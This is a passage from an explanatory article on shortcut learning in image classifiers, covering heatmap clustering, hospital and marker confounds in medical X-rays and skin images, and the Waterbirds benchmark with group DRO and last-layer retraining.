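Bach and colleagues had noticed the mark by looking at heatmaps, but nobody can examine every heatmap for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the heatmaps into groups. It makes a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks each one to a 20 by 20 grid, and links it to the heatmaps most like it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps with many links within them and few links to other groups.

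The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. These numbers summarise how the whole network is connected. Four separate groups give four eigenvalues of exactly zero. If the groups overlap a little, there are four small eigenvalues and then a jump to larger ones. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model has a good reason for its answers.

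SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the copyright mark in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves instead of their heatmaps did not separate out the mark, because it covers so few pixels.

The researchers already knew about the mark by then, so a better test of SpRAy was a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square images, so its developers had padded other images by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes this mostly produced bands of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The network handled horses properly,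 but it had a different shortcut that came partly from the way people had prepared the images.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

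They then used four methods to make heatmaps of tagged images and compared the results with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
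| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when a model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. For the dog photographs, the ranges for the two kinds of model overlap almost completely, so a user who sees a highlighted tag cannot tell whether the model is defective.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of defective and normal models on such images and concluded that nothing would alert the user. Their measurements don't clearly support this, because the heatmaps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they class as weak. But a developer usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and a difference would not show what was wrong. None of the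 heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answers depend on a concept the user defines, worked better. It detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms, although it also missed the blur. But users can only test for concepts they have already thought of, such as hospital tags.

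In the last experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were warned beforehand that the model might rely on a shortcut. Without the warning, the median rating of a defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, only the TCAV users rejected the defective model, giving it a median rating of 2, while those who saw heatmaps still gave it a 3.

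This doesn't contradict the result with the huskies, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME and the conditions were different. The 27 students had seen two errors that pointed to the snow, and many already suspected it. Together, the experiments suggest that explanations are useful for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue but much less useful for raising one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

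### Automatic discovery and repair

More recent work tries to make explanations more reliable or to automate the search. According to Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the common methods, LIME among them, can give opposite scores to the same feature in two images that a person cannot tell apart. They use explanations during training instead. A person or a program marks the irrelevant parts of the training images, and the training procedure minimises

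ordinary loss + λ × (greatest sensitivity to the marked pixels),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier method measured this sensitivity only at the training image itself. Ghitu and colleagues take the highest value over small changes to the marked pixels, so that the model cannot satisfy the penalty at one point and break it right beside it. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and their method worked with marks on only a fifth of the training images. But whoever marks the images must already know what is irrelevant, so this is a way to repair a shortcut rather than find one.

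In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara and Manickam (2026) sort heatmaps into recurring patterns, as SpRAy does. The groups they found in five collections, including face photographs and chest X-rays, had different error rates, which can help a developer decide which images to examine first. The heatmaps come from comparing the classifier with two others, one trained to recognise a sensitive attribute and one with reduced bias. Someone therefore has to choose the attribute in advance, and a shortcut unrelated to it could go unnoticed.

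Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy its hardest test so far, using small datasets in which the misleading cue almost always matched the label, both in the training images and in the validation images that developers use to choose between models. They applied several repair methods, once with the true groups and once with groups found with SpRAy. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with very small groups. The second weakness is serious because the groups that conflict with a strong shortcut are usually very small.

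Repair methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images slightly so that the model's answer changes, then adds the altered copies to the training set. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Delzer and Bender also found that the shortage of conflicting images made choosing between repaired models unreliable. If only three validation pictures show a husky on snow, a single lucky answer can raise a model's accuracy on that group from 33% to 67%.

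## Hospital marks and rulers in medical images

Medical images contain many traces of where they come from. A radiographer places a small metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, each make of X-ray machine produces its own contrast, and a dermatologist may lay a ruler next to a mole. These traces are not signs of disease, but they can predict the diagnosis if the sick and healthy patients in a collection come from different hospitals or machines.

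### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays also works at hospitals that did not supply its training images. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, and used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana.

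| Source | X-rays | Patients | Pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected cases against false alarms. This area equals the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All results below are for patients whose X-rays were not in the training data.

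| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at only one of the two large hospitals did significantly worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

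The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 on test images from NIH and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai, but 0.931 when Zech and colleagues pooled the two sets. The pooled AUC is higher because it also includes comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals, and for those pairs the hospital alone is a strong clue to the diagnosis.

Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and simply gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Pairs from the same hospital tie and count as half. The rule's AUC is then

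AUC = (a + b) / 2,

where a is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other X-rays that come from NIH. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the disease rates in the first table, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.80, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it scored 0.861. A method that never looks at the picture therefore beat both single-hospital networks on their home ground, though only because the pooled test was so much easier.

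The drop in performance outside the training hospitals would be serious for a screening programme. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At that setting, the network trained on both hospitals cleared 71% of X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled images, but only 23% in Indiana. Its precision in Indiana was 1.3%, barely above the 1.0% it would get by flagging everyone. Precision is lower when a disease is rare, but the drop from 71% to 23% does not depend on how common pneumonia is.

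### How the hospital became a clue

A second network, trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal left-right markers helped, but covering them would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in image processing or file compression could leave traces of the hospital across the whole image.

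Training and using a network at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

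A network that can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from may not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues created five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases, then trained a new network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on pooled images | AUC in Indiana |
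|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on pooled images from the same two hospitals. None of that gain carried over to Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut because the researchers changed only the disease rates. It is less certain that the shortcut harmed the networks' performance in Indiana. The AUC there fell from 0.732 to 0.641, but with 39 cases the margins of error overlap.

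The hospitals also differed in what counted as pneumonia. The labels for Mount Sinai came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore reflect different labels rather than a shortcut. The researchers also shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for networks pretrained on ImageNet, which created a sensing limit in software rather than in the X-ray machine. Zech and colleagues warn that shrinking the images removes useful signs of disease and can push a network towards other cues.

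### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach to find out what such detectors learn. Their positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from the same NIH collection that Zech's group used.

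Joseph Janizek calls this arrangement "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 account by the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked. Every difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The dataset has no images from the groups that would reveal a shortcut, such as infected patients from the NIH. Some repair methods train a network to ignore an image's source, but here that would make it ignore the diagnosis too, because the two always match.

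The detector's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, according to DeGrave and colleagues. They describe this as losing half of the model's performance, which is right if performance means how far the AUC is above 0.5, the score for random guessing. The Allen School writes that accuracy fell by half, but halving the AUC would leave it at about 0.5, no better than chance.

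DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts when the positive and negative images came from the same region. They trained another detector on the Valencia images and tested it on the first collection, but the AUC fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70. The two sources still differed despite the shared region, because the Valencia negatives all came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

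DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on the outside images, so the size of the model did not explain it. The infected patients in scientific papers might also have had more visible disease than those in Valencia, some of whom had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

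### Finding the shortcuts by editing X-rays

To find out which cues the detectors used, DeGrave and colleagues started with heatmaps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The hospital tag experiments in the previous section showed that a heatmap can highlight a cue the model does not rely on, so heatmaps alone could not establish which cues the detectors used.

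Next they trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each generator was paired with a second network trained to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones of the target class, so the generator had to learn to change the features that differed between the classes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so they were responding to features that the generators had changed. This test does not show how much they relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

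The most direct evidence came from editing one feature at a time. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the detector's predicted probability of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the positive image placed on the negative one | −13.86 to −0.01 | about 1 in a million to 50% |
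| Marker from the negative image placed on the positive one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% |

As a control, they also swapped or inserted 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. The marker alone raised the negative patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from almost zero to about 50%. The other two edits had large effects in log odds but would not have changed the diagnosis at an ordinary 50% threshold. The table shows that the detector used these cues, but it covers too few images to estimate how many patients the detector would have misdiagnosed because of them.

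Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a detector can use signs of sex to gain accuracy at both. Such cues could account for part of the 0.76 on outside images, so even that score may overstate how well the detector recognised the disease.

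These detectors probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Better-matched images seem to reduce the problem. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a network trained on 19,784 images, 5,725 of them positive, all from one health system in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.84 to 0.87 within that system and 0.77 to 0.83 on seven outside collections. The internal score was far below DeGrave's 0.992, but it predicted performance elsewhere much better.

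*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before building a detector. It uses separate networks that each respond to only one suspected cue, such as sharpness. If a network can tell positive images from negative ones, its cue is a possible shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as patient position.

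### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, although a knee X-ray should not plausibly show either. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

The study was meant to show how easily a network finds an indirect connection, not that a knee reveals what its owner eats. An X-ray can reveal something about a patient's sex and age and about the clinic that took it, and eating habits vary with all of these. A network that recognises the clinic can therefore do better than chance at predicting whether a patient eats beans, without any direct link between eating beans and the knee.

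The beer result is close to the AUC of 0.750 that Zech's pneumonia network achieved at the NIH. The tasks are different, so the pneumonia network wasn't necessarily as useless, but an AUC in that range is not enough to establish that an image contains medical evidence of the thing predicted. This matters most when researchers announce that a network can detect something in a scan that no doctor can, because a radiologist can't check the image for it the way they can check for pneumonia by seeing whether the lungs look diseased.

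### Pen marks and rulers on skin

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and neural networks can check these pictures for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) describes a 2019 study in which Julia Winkler and her colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested whether the ink misleads a network.

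The network had learned from more than 120,000 skin images. The test used 130 skin lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed each lesion unmarked and again with violet surgical pen marks, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

| Version of the pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
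| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Precision fell from 56% (22 melanomas among 39 flagged lesions) to 28% (23 among 81). Because each lesion appeared in every version, differences between patients cannot explain the change. The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the uncropped pictures without ink, so other parts of the surrounding skin may also have misled the network. But cropping also makes the mole fill more of the picture, which could have helped.

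Rulers can have a similar effect. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler. In their collection, pictures with rulers were more likely to show cancer.

Winkler, Sies and Fink later tested the scale bars that some dermatoscopes add to a picture. Adding a bar did not significantly change the share of melanomas the network caught. But four of the bars sharply reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, to between 0% and 43.9%.

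Only two bars significantly reduced the AUC, which was 0.953 without a bar and 0.520 with the worst one, almost the same as guessing. The AUC can stay the same even when many more moles cross the threshold, because a bar that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change how melanomas rank against moles. A clinic that always uses the same bar could raise the threshold to compensate, but that would not work if only some pictures had bars or if the bar changed the ranking.

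### When a mark reflects a doctor's concern

Gwern objects that a ruler or pen mark is informative, because a doctor who measures or outlines a mole is usually worried about it. If doctors mostly mark the moles that turn out to be cancerous, a network that scores a mole as more likely to be cancerous because of ink is using good evidence. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues more generally that dataset bias is real but the tank story exaggerates the danger.

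*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have grown into deeper skin from those that have not. The researchers kept images with surgical ink marks in the dataset. They thought the marks were probably less of a problem than in Winkler's test, because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal. But they acknowledged that doctors might outline the more suspicious-looking melanomas more often, so the ink could still help the network tell the two groups apart.

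Winkler's team marked both harmless moles and melanomas, which removed any link between the ink and a doctor's concern. This was the right way to test whether the network responds to ink, but it does not show how many mistakes the network would make in a clinic where doctors mark only the moles that worry them.

Even if the ink predicts melanoma well, it may give no new information to the doctor who drew it. Suppose the doctor thinks a mole has a 20% chance of being a melanoma, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the network examines the mole independently, and its alarm is four times as common for melanomas as for harmless moles that look equally worrying to the doctor, an alarm raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. If the alarm comes only from the ink, the chance should stay at 20%, and a doctor who treats the alarm as a second opinion counts their own suspicion twice.

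A field trial would need to include every patient who comes to a clinic with a suspicious mole, rather than a selection from its archive. The doctor would record a risk estimate before seeing the network's answer, and staff would photograph each mole before and after any normal marking. The researchers would need to establish the true diagnosis for every mole, through a biopsy or long enough follow-up. If they checked only the moles that doctors removed, they would miss melanomas among the unmarked ones.

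With this information, they could measure how much more common melanoma is among marked moles and how far the ink changes the network's answers. The decisive test would compare doctors working alone with doctors who see the network's score for either the unmarked or the marked picture. If scores for the marked picture lead to better decisions, the ink is a fair cue in that clinic. If only scores for the unmarked picture help, staff should photograph the mole for the network before marking it. The trial would also have to include clinics with different marking habits, because ink gives a network very little information at a clinic where nurses mark every mole.

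### Answering questions without the picture

Zech's rule, which used only the hospital, showed how well a method could score without examining the lungs. Researchers can run a similar check on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, by giving the model the question without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness* and found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the correct answer.

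Medical questions offer many clues besides the image. A question may describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, which can make some answer choices implausible. A model may also have seen a published case during training. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the images and 70% without them, the images add only 10 percentage points, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the model can read a scan.

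The check is limited because a model that can answer from the text may still use the picture when it has one, and doctors also rely on a patient's history. A better test of image reading would keep only questions that people cannot answer from the text. It could also replace the picture with one that has a different correct answer, to find out whether the model's response changes. This resembles DeGrave's swapped markers, except that a sound model should respond to this change.

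### What an outside test has to include

Delzer and Bender mention networks that used the staining habits of particular laboratories to detect cancer in tissue samples. A test on samples from the same laboratories would not reveal this. The usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. The X-ray studies show that external validation needs more than one extra dataset.

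Developers should report results for each hospital separately, because pooling hospitals with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.805 can produce an AUC of 0.931. They should also fix the alarm threshold before they see the new images. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to keep the detection rate near 95%, which made the comparison between hospitals fair. But a hospital that installs a model can do this only if it has already collected and diagnosed enough cases of its own. The probabilities predicted by Zech and colleagues' networks were also unreliable outside the training hospital. Their calibration slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, where a slope of 1 means that predicted risks vary in step with the real ones.

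When estimating how much pneumonia a network catches, the number of sick patients matters more than the total number of images. Indiana supplied 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 were pneumonia cases. The network trained on both hospitals caught 38 of them, or 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to almost 100%. With 400 cases and a true detection rate of 95%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

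A model may also need new tests at the hospital that supplied its training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, compared two sets of COVID-19 patients from one institution. A model built on the first set (9,860 patients seen up to February 2021) had an AUC of 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on the second (5,893 patients seen up to January 2022). The periods overlapped, so the passage of time may not explain the whole difference, but the result shows that a model can perform worse on a new group of patients even at the same institution.

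Some shortcuts will pass all of these tests because they come from medical practices common to all hospitals. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could score well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who most need it, those who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no tube yet. To catch this, evaluators have to report results for untreated patients separately. Zech and colleagues also call for trials that measure doctors' diagnostic accuracy on new patients in the setting where they will use the network.

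## Benchmarks with known shortcuts, from Waterbirds to vision-language models

With hospital X-rays, researchers have to work out afterwards which cues a network used. Remedies are easier to compare when researchers plant the shortcut themselves, because they then know which images conflict with it. The best-known such dataset is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

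### Pasting birds onto backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues started with bird photographs in which annotators had recorded the species and marked the exact pixels of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land.

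| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes but swaps both the bird and the background, so that the 3,498 landbirds on land, for example, become waterbirds on water. The swapped version is wrong, because Sagawa and colleagues state that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

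A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Land is the stronger cue, since 98% of the images with a land background show a landbird, while 85% of those with a water background show a waterbird. A waterbird in a forest therefore conflicts with the stronger cue, and the network has only 56 such images to learn from.

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, so a network can still get a high average by using the background.

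A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the training set, so even a 40% error rate there lowers the average by only half a percentage point. The network also classified every training image correctly, including all the exceptions. It had memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

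The researchers chose the 95% themselves, so the result shows that a network will rely on a planted cue when the cue predicts the label in the training data. It doesn't show how often such cues occur in practice or how much harm they do there, because the number of errors depends on the share of images that conflict with the cue.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which instead looks for the network weights θ that

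minimise the largest L_g(θ) over all groups g,

where L_g is the average loss on the training images in group g. Lowering the loss on landbirds in forests gains nothing as long as another group is doing worse.

An earlier algorithm trained on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable. Their algorithm gives each of the four groups an importance q_g, and the four values add up to 1. For each training image, it multiplies the q_g of the image's group by exp(η × loss), where the constant η sets how fast the importance shifts, and then rescales all four values to add up to 1 again. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the loss on that image, with a step proportional to q_g.

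For example, suppose all four groups start with an importance of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. With η = 0.5, processing one image from each group raises the fourth group's importance to 0.46 and lowers the others to 0.18 each. As the network improves on the fourth group, its importance grows more slowly and another group can overtake it. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

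The new objective did not solve the problem on its own. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups and leaves the algorithm almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalizing large weights at 10,000 times the usual strength or by ending training after a single pass through the data.

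| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

The same restrictions that helped group DRO made ordinary training much worse. A network that cannot fit everything must lose accuracy somewhere, and with ordinary training it loses accuracy in the rarest group. Under the usual settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues also tested, but group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Their description of the two methods as similarly poor under those settings is therefore true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds.

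Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training focuses on the small group for longer. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C = 4 overcompensated, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

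After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average. Simply sampling all four groups equally often during training gave 88.0% on the worst group and 95.1% on average. Most of the gain on Waterbirds therefore comes from balancing the groups, and group DRO's more elaborate objective adds a few points. That objective mattered more on a collection of sentence pairs, where equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

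Both methods need a group label for every training image, though not for the images the network classifies in use. Someone must suspect the background before training and record it for thousands of images. A rough guess at the shortcut can be enough if it is closely related to the real one. In an experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The researchers withheld the gender labels and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four unrelated attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

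The validation set also helped, because Sagawa and colleagues used it to choose the settings and it contained far more conflicting images than a random sample of the training data would. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and less reliable with a skewed validation set.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether a network that relies on the background still learns anything about birds. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the usual way, then tested them on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

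| Share of training images whose background fits the bird | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds well when the background was removed. It had learned what distinguishes the birds but relied too much on the background.

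All these networks had been trained on ImageNet first, so some of their information about birds may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those Shah's group used, with a simple digit above a more complex object. Some of these networks got every image in the worst group wrong, yet the numbers inside them still contained enough information to identify the lower object. This was not true in the hardest case, where the digit always matched the label and the lower object was a car or a truck. When the digit matched only 99% or 95% of the time, the networks did contain information about the vehicle. These results are consistent with Shah's finding that the networks' answers did not depend on the vehicles, but they show that a network may still hold information that it does not use.

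The remedy follows from how these networks are built. All the layers except the last act as an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers f₁ to f_d called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d + b.

Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each with the value +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". If the weights are 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird in a forest scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.2, with the same encoder, gives the picture a score of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the network classifies it correctly.

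In deep feature reweighting, or DFR, developers first train the whole network as usual, without group labels, and then discard its last layer. They balance a small set of labelled images by keeping all the images from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others. They run these images through the remaining layers, which stay fixed, and fit a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression, a standard method for finding weights that separate two classes. They add a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, because there are few images and many features. Kirichenko and colleagues did this ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights.

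| Method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% / 74.9% | 95.3% / 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO and took far less compute, because it leaves most of the network unchanged. Ordinary training scored 74.9% on the worst group in this comparison and 60.0% in Sagawa's first experiment, so differences of a few points between papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

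The comparison is also not quite even, because last-layer retraining used the validation images to fit weights, while group DRO used them only to choose settings. But group DRO needed group labels for the whole training set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that almost every method needs some images with group labels for tuning, and that developers who have those images should also train on them. They also found that retraining on images the network had already seen worked less well than retraining on new ones.

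*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) restates the main requirement, a small balanced set of images that the shortcut does not affect. No one could have assembled such a set from the COVID-19 X-rays in the previous section, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. Later researchers tried to relax this requirement. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method that needs no balanced set. It gives more weight to held-out images the network misclassifies, on the assumption that many of them conflict with the shortcut.

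Retraining only the last layer is not always enough. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people mostly use shape. Researchers can measure this with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In Kirichenko's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining the last layer on copies of ImageNet pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those copies raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% and 60.3% respectively.

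### When only eight pictures conflict with the shortcut

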